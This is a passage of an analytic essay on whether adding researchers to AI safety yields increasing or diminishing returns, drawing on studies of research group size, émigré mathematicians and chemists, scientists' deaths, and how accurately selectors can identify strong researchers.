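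The data come from the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded research at British universities. A "group" here is the staff one university submitted in one subject, which may be a whole department. Kenna and Berche scored each group with the formula England used to distribute funds: the percentage of work graded world-leading, plus three sevenths of the percentage graded internationally excellent, plus one seventh of the percentage graded internationally recognised. They plotted the scores against group size and fitted two straight lines that meet at N_c. The lower sizes in the table come from their paper, and the upper ones come from a later review, *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015).

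| Discipline | Lower critical size | Upper critical size |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or less | 4 or less |
| Economics and econometrics | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 11 ± 3 |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 13 ± 2 |
| Philosophy and theology | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 19 ± 3 |
| Biology | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 21 ± 4 |
| Physics | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 25 ± 5 |
| Chemistry | 18.1 ± 6.4 | 36 ± 13 |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 41 ± 8 |
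| Computer science (three candidates) | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 | 11, 33 or 49 |

Computer science is the discipline closest to technical AI safety, and its three estimates fit about equally well. Kenna and Berche suspect that it combines several subfields with different ways of working. They left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern there, and in chemistry a single straight line fits almost as well as two. Across the subjects they report, the model accounts for between 20% and 75% of the variation in quality. Some groups differ sharply from the average pattern. Lancaster had the highest quality score in physics with only 26 physicists, compared with 141 at Cambridge, the largest group.

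The correlation also doesn't prove that size improves quality, since good groups attract money and staff. Kenna and Berche answer that if success were the main cause of size, size and quality should rise together up to the maximum possible score, with no bend before it. This doesn't follow, because successful groups could stop growing in proportion to their quality when universities limit their posts, which would change the shape of the plot. The comparison with French data doesn't settle the matter either, because the French assessments covered broader groupings, in which a breakpoint would not be visible.

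### Why a field is different from a group

Once physics departments reach 25 people, the next recruits can found another department, so the gains from adding people to the field as a whole need not shrink at 25. A field of 1,000 can also consist mostly of groups that are too small. AI safety has many tiny organisations, so the model would predict large gains from enlarging or merging some of them, even if the field as a whole has diminishing returns. Outside collaborators would reduce those gains, and an organisation's headcount does not show how many it has.

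The panels also graded each group's work separately. Two departments could each earn a high grade for solving the same problem, although the second solution adds little to the field. The quality scores therefore barely reflect duplication between groups or the exhaustion of easy problems, though both affect what the whole field achieves.

Other studies of universities have had mixed results. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reviews eight studies and finds constant returns in British economics research, decreasing returns on average at American universities, and no single pattern in Dutch economics and business research. The two studies of whole countries mostly found increasing returns. These studies count outputs such as papers, citations and patents, and some also count teaching, so they don't measure progress on a particular problem.

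### The costs of coordination

The N(N−1)/2 links that Kenna and Berche treat as a source of strength also take time to maintain. A team of 10 has 45 possible contacts, a team of 100 has 4,950, and a field of 1,100 has 604,450. If every contact took half an hour a week, each member of a team of 80 would spend 39.5 hours a week talking to the others. Teams avoid this by splitting into smaller groups. If 100 people form ten groups of ten, and each group appoints one person to talk to the representatives of the other nine, they need 495 contacts instead of 4,950, though information may travel more slowly and some useful meetings never happen.

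Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose five programmers have 20 person-weeks of work left, so they will finish in four weeks. Two newcomers need four weeks of training, and each takes up half of one colleague's time. The team completes 16 person-weeks in that time, then needs another four sevenths of a week to finish, so hiring has delayed it by about four days. With 100 person-weeks left, the same two hires would bring the finish forward from 20 weeks to 16. A research team that has to test a model before its release next month is like the team with 20 person-weeks left, while one that expects to work for years is like the team with 100.

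Open-source software projects keep public records of who changed each file and when, which researchers can use to measure how output changes with team size. Two research teams at ETH Zurich drew opposite conclusions from such records. Didier Sornette's team found that output tended to rise more than in proportion to team size, whereas Ingo Scholtes's team found that it rose less than in proportion in all 58 projects it studied. The teams studied different projects, and Scholtes's included only those with more than 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, applied both methods to both sets of projects and found that the choice of projects explained only part of the disagreement. They found increasing returns in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects when they used Sornette's method, and diminishing returns in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's set when they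 used Scholtes's.

Both methods had biases. Sornette's team kept only statistically significant slopes, which tended to remove low ones. Without that filter, the number of Scholtes's projects with increasing returns fell from 55 to 42. Scholtes's team included the first days of each project, when a few people may upload earlier work, making small teams look unusually productive. After Gut and Goldman dropped the first 330 days, Scholtes's method showed increasing returns in 11 of his remaining 57 projects instead of none. The sign of the effect depended on these choices even though every edit was on record, so we should be wary of any β estimated from AI safety's far poorer data.

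*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) used a better-balanced sample of 201 projects, with teams of 2 to about 1,700 people. Output per person was lower in larger teams, and changes in how the developers collaborated could explain the decline. People were less productive when more of their edits were to code that someone else had written. Gut and Goldman summarise the results as slightly increasing returns for teams below 20 and diminishing returns for larger ones. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the analysis with four tools for extracting the data and found lower output per person in larger teams with all of them. The turning point of about 20 is within the range of Kenna and Berche's estimates for computer science, but edits to shared code are a poor stand-in for discoveries, because a programmer has to fit new code to what others have written, while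 a researcher can often ignore most of the field.

### The S-shaped curve

If mutual help dominates at first, and coordination, duplication and exhaustion dominate later, output follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Kenna's later retrospective, *Two cultures* (2020), uses a logistic curve, which has this shape, for the average quality of research groups of different sizes. A simple version for the total output of a field is

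output = M × N² / (N² + h²)

where M is the level that output approaches and h is the size at which it reaches half that level. While N is far below h, output rises roughly with N², as the number of pairs does. The table uses stipulated values of 1,000 for M and 300 for h.

| Researchers | Output | Average value | Added by one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 200 | 308 | 1.54 | 2.13 |
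| 300 | 500 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 400 | 640 | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| 500 | 735 | 1.47 | 0.78 |

Marginal value peaks at the bend, which is at h/√3, or about 173 researchers. Average value peaks later, at 300. Between these sizes, each newcomer adds less than the last but still more than the average researcher, so β is still above 1 in this range. The formula levels off at the top for convenience. A real field might keep climbing slowly past the bend, as it would with logarithmic returns.

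Finding the bend requires measuring output at three or more field sizes. In the example, successive additions of 100 researchers add 100, 208, 192, 140 and 95 units, so the gain from each addition peaks near the second hundred. Comparing growth rates shows only whether marginal value is above average value. It is if a 10% rise in headcount raises output by more than 10%, but the field may already be past the bend. Both tests require a consistent output measure and constant other inputs, and AI safety has neither.

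Without such data, the best evidence is what happens to existing researchers after someone joins. Returns are probably still increasing if others quickly use newcomers' tools and results, and if projects stall for lack of one specialist. They are probably diminishing if several teams race to publish the same result, or if people spend more time keeping up with each other's work than it saves them. This can vary between branches of a field. Because control is a much smaller branch than interpretability, another researcher may help colleagues more in control.

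### Two views of AI safety

Some people in AI safety think the field is "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not agreed on basic concepts and methods. If so, there may be few easy results to use up, and someone who finds the right foundations could make everyone else far more productive. More researchers would also try more research agendas, raising the chance that at least one agenda is right.

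When easy results are lacking, returns increase only if an early success, or a partial one, gives later researchers something to build on. Suppose instead that each researcher tries a different approach and each approach independently has a 1% chance of being right. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 researchers and 87% with 200, so the second hundred add less than the first. If later work does build on early successes, the field's position on the curve depends more on what it has discovered than on its headcount, and a field of 1,100 people with nothing yet to build on could still be on the lower part.

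The opposing view is that returns have been roughly logarithmic from the start. One supporter allowed for slightly increasing returns within the first 100 people or the first $100 million, but AI safety now has well over 100 people, so that exception would no longer apply to a new recruit. The two sides disagree about whether the field is missing foundations and whether more people would help find them, and counting researchers or papers can't settle that.

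Another possibility is that much of the progress comes from people outside the dedicated organisations. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay, estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. It multiplies that number by the share of their work that bears on the safety of present systems, then by the share of such work that also helps to control much more advanced ones. The essay counts this work as 80% less effective than dedicated research and still concludes that the academic contribution is of the same order of magnitude as that of dedicated researchers. Its examples include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail.

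The result depends heavily on the two shares. If 1.4% of the work of 90,000 academics is relevant, that is equivalent to 1,260 people, or 252 dedicated researchers after the 80% discount. If only 0.5% is relevant, it is equivalent to 90 dedicated researchers. One critic thought that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work by value, and noted that the essay listed nine contributions by academics from two decades but two more important ones by dedicated researchers from 2019 alone. The critic's main reason was that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working on something else will rarely solve its core problems by accident. The essay calls its estimates rough, and its author accepted that weighting contributions by value would be better than counting researchers.

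A large academic contribution lowers the value of one more dedicated researcher working alone, but a dedicated researcher can also make academic work more useful. If a benchmark or a clear problem statement raised the effectiveness of the 1,260 people above from 20% to 21% of the dedicated level, it would add the equivalent of 12.6 dedicated researchers.

Another reader of the essay suggested that a field branches as it grows. New branches give newcomers fresh problems, some of them easy, so output across AI research can keep rising even as older branches are exhausted. But new branches also spread effort more widely, so unless alignment becomes one of the main branches, a smaller share of each new cohort's work will be relevant to it. The returns to general academic growth will then fall faster than the returns to dedicated research.

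## What happened when other fields gained or lost researchers?

Successful fields attract researchers, so a rise in both headcount and output doesn't show what the extra researchers contributed. Political upheavals and sudden deaths provide a better test, because they change the number of researchers in some branches of a science but not others, for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. Economists can compare the affected branches with the rest.

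### Crowding out in American mathematics

Until about 1990, Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart. Soviet authorities opened letters from abroad, and researchers needed special permission to publish outside the country. The two communities came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

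In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran followed 29,392 mathematicians who had been active in the United States before 1990 and calculated how closely each person's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects. A statistician would barely have noticed the Soviet émigrés, while an expert on integral equations gained both knowledgeable colleagues and new rivals. The émigrés came to write about 12% of American papers in the ten most Soviet-style subjects, while their share stayed below 4% in the ten most American subjects.

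After 1992, an American mathematician whose work matched the Soviet mix perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the American average of 6.8. But hardly anyone's work matched so closely. On a scale where a perfect match is 1, the average for Americans who supervised doctoral students was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers over the same period. Estimates of the effect are at least as large for 2000 to 2008 as for the 1990s.

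Mathematicians with less than ten years' experience suffered most. For them, complete overlap in research fields roughly tripled the chance of giving up publishing in any given year. The effect on more experienced mathematicians was much smaller and could have been zero. The quarter of Americans with the most overlap also wrote about 15% fewer papers that ranked in the top 5% by citations. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this loss but did not gain either, and they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with.

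Borjas and Doran then asked whether the émigrés' own papers made up for what the Americans lost. They used two methods to estimate how much the Americans would have published without the influx. They projected each person's earlier career forward for 1992 to 1999, and for 1992 to 2008 they used data from the whole period and removed the estimated effect of overlap.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
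|---|---|---|
| Expected from the Americans without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by the Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by the émigrés in the United States | 371 | 433 |
| Combined total, compared with the expected number | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. The émigrés' marginal value was negative by the 1990s estimate and about two thirds of their own published output by the longer-period estimate. But the average émigré published four times as many papers after 1992 as the average American mathematician, so a university that judged its new professors by their publication lists would have thought that American mathematics had gained a great deal.

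One cause was a shortage of academic jobs. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time mathematicians in departments that award doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the 82 leading institutions it fell. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American universities, and all of them refused.

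The shortage of posts may not explain the whole loss. The average American published 0.4 papers a year, so if each of the 336 émigrés had pushed one average American out of research, about 134 papers a year would have been lost. That is close to the longer estimate of 149 but far below the 1990s estimate of 607.

Competition for journal space could explain some of the rest. Across 26 countries, Borjas and Doran found larger losses where more émigrés had settled and where local mathematicians already published in the same journals as foreigners. These factors account for about 80% of the differences among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, though ten is a small sample.

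If journals have a fixed number of pages, a count of papers can't show whether researchers are learning more overall. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, offered a way forward. The share of American citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. Citations to the combined work of Americans and émigrés were about 4% higher than expected, which is within the margin of error. Borjas and Doran conclude that the country may have exchanged some proofs for slightly more interesting ones, but that the proofs nobody published might have led to something more important.

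### Growth in American chemistry

In April 1933, a German law removed Jews from the civil service, which included the universities. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria, 93 lost their posts over the next eight years, and 26 of them later worked in the United States.

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) used patents to estimate how the arrival of émigré chemists affected American invention. German and Austrian academic chemists held patents in 166 of the US Patent Office's classes of invention. In 60 of these classes, at least one émigré took out a patent between 1920 and 1970. The study compared them with the remaining 106, where only other German chemists had patents. The outcome was the number of patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés.

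American inventors received an average of 149 patents a year in each émigré class before 1933 and 287 afterwards. In the comparison classes, the average rose only from 218 to 249. After adjusting for the age of each class, trends among foreign inventors and other factors, Moser and colleagues attribute 75 extra patents per class per year to the émigrés, an increase of 31%. Counting citations from later patents gives an increase of 34%, so the additional patents don't seem to have been trivial.

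The émigrés might have moved into fields that were already about to grow. To guard against this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody could have been planning for the American market of the 1940s. This raised the estimate to 71%. They argue that the estimate rose because anti-Semitism in American firms and universities had kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. When they allow each class to continue along its own earlier trend, many of the estimates for single years are no longer statistically significant, which makes the results less secure.

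Dividing the growth by the number of émigrés would also be a mistake, because the 31% is better read as the effect of a whole wave of arrivals, of unknown size. An extra 75 patents in each of 60 classes comes to 4,500 a year, or about 3,000 after allowing for patents that belong to several classes. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés took out any American patents between 1920 and 1970, and they had 157 in total. It is hard to believe that so few people caused such a large increase. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were part of a larger movement, and they identify another 34 young German chemists who came to the United States and patented mostly in the same classes.

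The growth came from new inventors rather than from higher productivity among Americans who were already inventing. Each émigré class attracted about 58 additional inventors a year, 44 of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Moser and colleagues traced 210,410 people who had patented before 1933. Those who worked mainly in émigré fields did no better afterwards than the others, and slightly worse after adjusting for career stage.

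Some of the influence passed through collaborators. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them without the émigré. Part of that rise comes from how the group was selected, since it included only people with a joint patent. But they kept patenting at a high rate through the 1950s, when the émigrés were approaching retirement.

### Fixed posts and open fields

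In both cases, established researchers gained little or nothing from brilliant newcomers. The two studies reached conflicting results partly because they covered different people. The totals for mathematics include only the émigrés and people who had published before 1990. If Moser and colleagues had counted only established inventors, they would have found no growth either.

But the next generation of mathematicians does not seem to have made up the difference. Students with a Soviet adviser published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but only 3% of students had one. Students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style subjects published less than they otherwise would have. Borjas and Doran estimate that the average student gained 0.007 papers a year from the first effect and lost 0.038 from the second.

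The remaining difference is probably because chemistry had more room to grow. The Patent Office doesn't limit how many inventions it accepts in a year, and an inventor doesn't need a university post. The effects in chemistry also had longer to appear. The gap between émigré classes and the others was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, more than twenty years after the dismissals.

With the same skill and effort, a hypothetical newcomer who produces 2 units a year can add more or less to the field, depending on whether they displace or attract other researchers. If the number of posts is fixed and the newcomer takes the place of someone who produces 0.8 units and leaves the field as a result, the field gains 1.2 units a year. If an employer creates a new post for the newcomer, the field gains 2. If the newcomer's work also attracts another person, who produces 1 unit without taking an existing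 post, the field gains 3.

AI safety shares some features with both mathematics and chemistry. Researchers can publish preprints and blog posts, so they largely avoid the competition for journal space found in mathematics. But most of them still need a salary, and an organisation with a fixed budget can hire one applicant only by turning down another. The mathematics result is the better guide when that organisation fills a vacancy, while the chemistry result is more relevant when a newcomer brings in new money or starts work that others can join.

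### Colleagues and students left behind

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, studied how the dismissals of 1933 affected the scientists who stayed. He collected data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, and compared those left in departments that had lost eminent members with those in departments that had lost nobody. He found no sign that losing colleagues made the remaining scientists less productive, even when the people dismissed were among the best in their subjects.

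Waldinger's result makes it harder to read Kenna and Berche's correlation between group size and quality as proof that colleagues make each other better. If they did, quality should have fallen among those who remained in departments that lost scientists, and it did not. But his data end only five years after the first dismissals and cover established scientists in old disciplines. Someone working out the basic methods of a new field might depend more on nearby colleagues.

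Doctoral students whose leading professors had been expelled had worse careers, according to earlier work by Waldinger that Borjas and Doran summarise. An early version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that students depended on the people around them because, unlike professors, they had yet to build a professional network outside their university. It also reports that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked.

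Departments as a whole also suffered a lasting decline. As Moser and colleagues describe the finding, this was because the departments later hired weaker people, not because the remaining professors wrote less. In a small field, then, a senior researcher's largest effect on others may come through the people they train and attract. If so, a funder who looked at colleagues' publications a year or two after a senior appointment would miss most of that effect.

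### When a leading scientist dies

Co-authors also lose the most when a leading life scientist dies. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

How much a collaborator lost depended mainly on how close their research was to the star's, and much less on whether the two worked in the same place or had close social ties. This fits Waldinger's result, since professors in the same department often work on different things. MIT News, describing an early draft, reported that the decline began only several years after the death and that projects already under way did not suffer. If so, the collaborators had probably lost a source of new ideas, since losing the star's help with the work would have hurt current projects first.

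A small percentage can matter when it applies to many people. If a star has 40 collaborators who each produce one unit of research a year, a 5 to 8% fall in their output is a loss of 2 to 3.2 units a year, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. We shouldn't expect the same benefit from an average newcomer, who has few collaborators and less to teach them. Even for a star, the loss from a death may not equal the gain from an arrival. Collaborators may keep much of what they learned from the star, in which case the fall in output understates what the star gave them.

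It could also overstate what the star was worth to the field, because some people may have stayed away while the star was alive. Later research examined this by comparing subfields in which 452 eminent biomedical scientists had been active before their early deaths with similar subfields that had lost nobody. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the affected subfields, but people who had never worked with the scientists published more. These outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues had already suggested, in the conclusion that MIT News quoted, that when one circle of researchers shrinks after a death, another may slowly take its place.

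The newcomers would presumably have worked elsewhere otherwise, so one subfield's growth may have been partly another's loss. The results suggest that people already in a field can keep out others with useful ideas, perhaps without trying to, but they don't show that these fields were better off without their stars. In AI safety, a few senior people strongly influence which agendas receive money and mentoring. If outsiders hesitate there as they did in biomedicine, the person who would add most may be someone whose ideas those senior people find unfamiliar, and who is therefore less likely to apply or be chosen.

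### Young fields and very large ones

Studies of expulsions and deaths measure the effects of a few researchers at a time. To show how output changes as a field grows from a handful of people to thousands, studies have to follow whole fields over many years, and they can't observe what would have happened if the field had been a different size.

In 2008, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared the number of new papers with the number of new authors in several young fields, including cosmic inflation, prions and quantum computing. In each field, the number of new papers was proportional to a power of the number of new authors, the same kind of formula as the one with β. The exponent was above 1 in some fields and below 1 in others, so young fields don't always have increasing returns. This somewhat weakens the argument that AI safety must have them because it is new.

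These exponents, like any β fitted to a growing field, may partly reflect extra money and equipment. They are also affected by changes in the number of authors per paper. If the typical paper goes from two authors to four, the number of authors can double while the number of papers stays the same, and returns will appear to diminish even if each hour of work achieves as much as before.

Bettencourt and colleagues also found that contagion models describe the growth of these fields well. In these models, people who work on a topic pass their interest on to others, who spend time learning and then begin to publish and recruit. This resembles what happened in chemistry, where most of the growth came from people who were new to patenting. But a good fit does not prove that researchers recruited each other, because a field could grow along the same curve if a funder announced larger grants each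 year.

Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) examined citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As the number of papers published each year in a subject increased, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already famous. The list of the most-cited papers changed more slowly, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it. Chu and Evans think that readers who face too many new papers rely on well-known ones, so good new ideas go unnoticed.

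Age is another possible explanation, since subjects get older as they get larger. Researchers in an old subject may cite the same papers year after year because those papers settled its basic questions. In that case, fewer new papers deserve to become classics. But if the cause is that readers are overwhelmed, each paper a newcomer adds makes the others a little harder to find, an effect that doesn't show up in anyone's list of publications.

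AI safety is tiny by comparison, but its researchers may already have more to read than they can manage. Someone who read one paper every working day, or about 250 a year, could have read all 101 safety papers from the main machine-learning conferences of 2023, but only a third of the 744 from 2025. Specialists don't need to read everything, but the people who decide what to fund across the whole field come closer to needing to.

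### How far mathematics and chemistry resemble AI safety

The 336 émigré mathematicians were a small influx, equal to only 1.1% of the number of Americans in the study. If AI safety organisations are growing by 17 to 40% a year, they grow by that much every two to four weeks. A field used to such growth may be better at finding places for newcomers than American universities were in 1992, or it may run out of supervisors sooner.

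Israel is closer in scale to AI safety. It had 1,014 active mathematicians, nearly the same as AI safety's number of full-time equivalents, and 122 Soviet émigrés joined them, an increase of 12%. The estimated loss for Israelis with overlapping interests is a little over half the American one, but the margin of error is wide enough to include zero. Israeli mathematicians also belonged to a worldwide profession with established journals and departments, whereas AI safety has had to build many of its institutions as it grew.

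Papers, patents and citations measure progress in AI safety even less well than in mathematics or chemistry. Patents must describe something new, so counting them at least excludes exact repetitions. A proved theorem remains true, but a safety technique that works on today's models may fail on later ones, and by then it may have collected hundreds of citations. On the other hand, an evaluation that leads one company to change how it trains a model could prevent serious harm even if no one ever cites it.

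The researchers who arrived or left in these studies were also far from typical. Between 1992 and 2008, the median Soviet émigré in the United States published 21 papers, while the median American published one. The émigré chemists were professors or university lecturers, with an average age of 45 in 1933. Most recruits to AI safety are at the start of their careers, so they have less to teach their colleagues than those émigrés had. When posts are scarce, they are also more likely to end up like the young Americans who stopped publishing.

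## How much depends on the newcomer's skill and on who is already there?

The formula with β treats researchers as interchangeable, but what a newcomer adds depends partly on their skill. It also depends on who is already in the field, because a promising beginner may achieve little without an experienced researcher to supervise them.

### How much researchers differ

In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd (2021) reviewed the evidence on how unequal output is among people who do the same job. The distribution of output is heavy-tailed if a few people produce a large share of the total. If everyone produced the same amount, the top 1% would produce 1% of the total and the top 10% would produce 10%.

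| Measure | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | over 80% | not given |
| Scientists' citations over a whole career | 7.2% | 34% |
| Scientists' papers over a whole career | 4.0% | 24% |
| Output in jobs such as cook | 3.7% | 31% |
| Output in jobs such as mail carrier | 3.0% | 27% |

By the usual mathematical definition, scientists' output of papers is heavy-tailed and cooks' output is not, yet the top 1% have almost the same share in both. One reader of *How much does performance differ between people?* simulated several log-normal distributions, all heavy-tailed by definition, and found that the top 1% held between 1% and 9.5% of the total. Daniel and Todd advise asking how heavy a tail is instead of whether it is heavy. Some psychologists have made the stronger claim that job performance follows a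 power law, a distribution with an especially long tail. In *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017) argue that this conclusion does not follow from its premises.

In the distribution behind the table, compared with a scientist at the 80th percentile, one at the 90th has about 1.5 times as many citations and one at the 95th has about twice as many. Some career advice implies larger gaps. *How much do people differ in productivity* (80,000 Hours, 2021) says that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in a field such as scientific research could multiply someone's expected output several times. The citation gaps would probably be wider if the data included people who left research after a paper or two.

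That distribution comes from a model that Roberta Sinatra and colleagues fitted to 2,887 physicists with long careers. In the model, the number of citations a paper receives is

citations = Q × p

where Q is the scientist's ability factor, which stays the same throughout their career, and p is luck, which is drawn afresh for each paper. Luck varies far more than ability. A paper at the 99th percentile of luck gets 9.4 times as many citations as one with median luck, while a scientist at the 99th percentile of ability gets 2.9 times as many per paper as the median scientist. But luck largely averages out over dozens of papers, so whole careers differ mainly because of ability and, to a lesser extent, the number of papers. A single successful paper therefore reveals little about its author, and most applicants to AI safety programmes have written only a few papers, if any.

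### Citations and true contribution

Several readers objected that Daniel and Todd were measuring success instead of contribution. Researchers tend to cite the same well-known paper even if the next best is almost as good, so a small difference in quality can become a large difference in citations. One reader asked whether a scientist who gets 1,000 more citations than another deserves 1,000 times the funding. The other scientist's work might be nearly as good, and the more famous scientist might use it.

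Suppose two researchers independently develop almost the same test for deception in AI models. The first publishes a month earlier and gets 300 citations, while the second gets 30. Without the first researcher, the field would have had the test a month later. That month may matter, but anyone judging by citations would conclude that the first researcher contributed ten times as much.

Daniel agreed that talent need not explain differences in success, but replied that people who want to improve the world should still care more about outcomes than about effort or the amount of work done. That seems right, though citations are not the outcome they care about. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) raises a similar problem for competitions that include American research grants, where a heavy tail can arise either because early winners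 keep winning or because people had a fair chance to build up skill.

Researchers' true contributions could also be more unequal than their citation counts. A reader of a post about judging new researchers commented that many people in AI safety consider some of their colleagues' work nearly useless or even harmful. Suppose one researcher contributes 10 units, six contribute 1 each, and three do harm worth 2 units each. The last nine cancel out, so the field's net progress equals the best researcher's 10 units. Persuading one person to drop a harmful project would add 2 units, while recruiting an average researcher would add 1.

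### The last person admitted

If selectors admit the best candidates first, the last person they admit is less skilled than the average member. This lowers β even if nobody duplicates anyone else's work and the field never runs out of easy problems.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 places and that their future output is as unequal as the scientists' citations. The table compares selection by a perfect ranking, by a ranking that explains a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of output, and by lottery. One unit is what the average applicant would produce.

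| | Perfect ranking | Ranking that explains a quarter | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output of those admitted | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected output of the last person admitted | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Last person's output as a share of the average | 61% | 80% | 100% |
| Effect of doubling the places on total output | × 1.50 | × 1.72 | × 2 |

With perfect ranking, doubling the number of places raises output by half, which corresponds to a β of about 0.59. With the less accurate ranking, β is about 0.79. Better selection widens the gap between the last person chosen and the average, but it also makes both better. A field may therefore have a low β because it chose its first members well.

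The 100th and 101st candidates have almost the same expected output, so the last recruit may add almost nothing if they take the next candidate's place. But an excellent recruit who would otherwise never have heard of the field can add more than its average member. Persuading more people to apply can therefore be worthwhile even when accepting weaker candidates is not. If outreach doubled the number of applicants without lowering their quality, and the field still had 100 places, total output would rise by 29% with perfect ranking and by 14% with the less accurate one.

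### How early can anyone recognise a good researcher?

The benefit of selection depends on how much candidates differ in predicted performance, and they differ less in that than in performance measured afterwards. Daniel and Todd's best guess is that predicted performance in complex work is often heavy-tailed too, but they call this debatable. The review left them slightly less confident that very heavy tails are common. Sinatra's model can estimate a scientist's ability from their first 20 papers, but someone hiring a recent graduate has to judge much earlier.

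The most direct evidence from AI safety is an anonymous senior researcher's small test of their own judgement, published in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023). The researcher listed people they had met before 2021, recalled how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated how promising each seemed now. For the 60 who had been junior and already motivated by AI safety, the rating had risen by an average of 0.05 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

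The average change was close to zero, so the researcher was neither too generous nor too harsh overall, but they were much less accurate about individuals. Most of the ratings were between 5 and 8, and the standard deviation is nearly half of that range. The two people who ended up with the highest ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". People with the highest first ratings mostly stayed where they were or slipped a little, while those with low ones varied more and tended to rise. We should expect this if first impressions contain a lot of chance, because an unusually high or low rating is then partly a mistake.

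The true error was probably larger. The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, and knowing how people's careers had turned out may have pulled the remembered ratings toward the current ones. The current ratings are also one person's opinion, often based on a web search.

LawrenceC adds several stories of early rejection. In 2015, a workshop organiser told LawrenceC, who later worked at several safety organisations, that they were probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute. Beth Barnes never reached the interview stage for an internship at a large technology company, and an AI lab where she worked discussed firing her, but by 2023 she was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center. These stories show that selectors sometimes make serious mistakes. We can't estimate how often from them, because they leave out people who gave up after a rejection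 and people whom selectors had judged correctly.

MATS, a fellowship in which established researchers mentor newcomers, provides a larger sample. *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026) compares applications with mentors' later ratings, but it needs caution because it is unsigned, apparently machine-assisted and of unconfirmed provenance. It reports that a coding test predicted who was admitted but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, the application data as a whole explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives this as less than 25%, although two of the three results are higher.

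Two biases distort these percentages in opposite directions. Only admitted applicants have ratings, and they were already similar in the qualities that selectors looked for. The coding test could therefore be good at excluding weak applicants and still appear worthless among those who passed it. But a formula with several predictors will partly fit a sample of 60 people by chance, which exaggerates its accuracy. The worked example's figure of a quarter is a reasonable guess for fellows, but the true share for all applicants could be higher.

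Rough predictions can be more accurate than this. Each additional point at the International Mathematical Olympiad goes with 4.5% more citations later, so a ten-point gap corresponds to about 55% more. A Canadian programme rates inventions, and its ratings can be checked because many inventors who receive a bad one start a company anyway. A reader told Daniel and Todd that 55% of the inventions with the highest rating succeeded commercially, and none of those with the lowest did. Another reader thought that the assessors could pick out the top 2% but could hardly distinguish among the rest of the top fifth.

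In the worked example, selectors whose ranking explains a quarter of the variation would still turn away about half of the ten best candidates, compared with nine of the ten under a lottery. Selection is therefore worthwhile, but a rejection is weak evidence that someone would have contributed little. Programmes could recover some of the strong candidates they reject with little effort, by encouraging applicants who narrowly missed a place to apply again or by passing their names to similar programmes.

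### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

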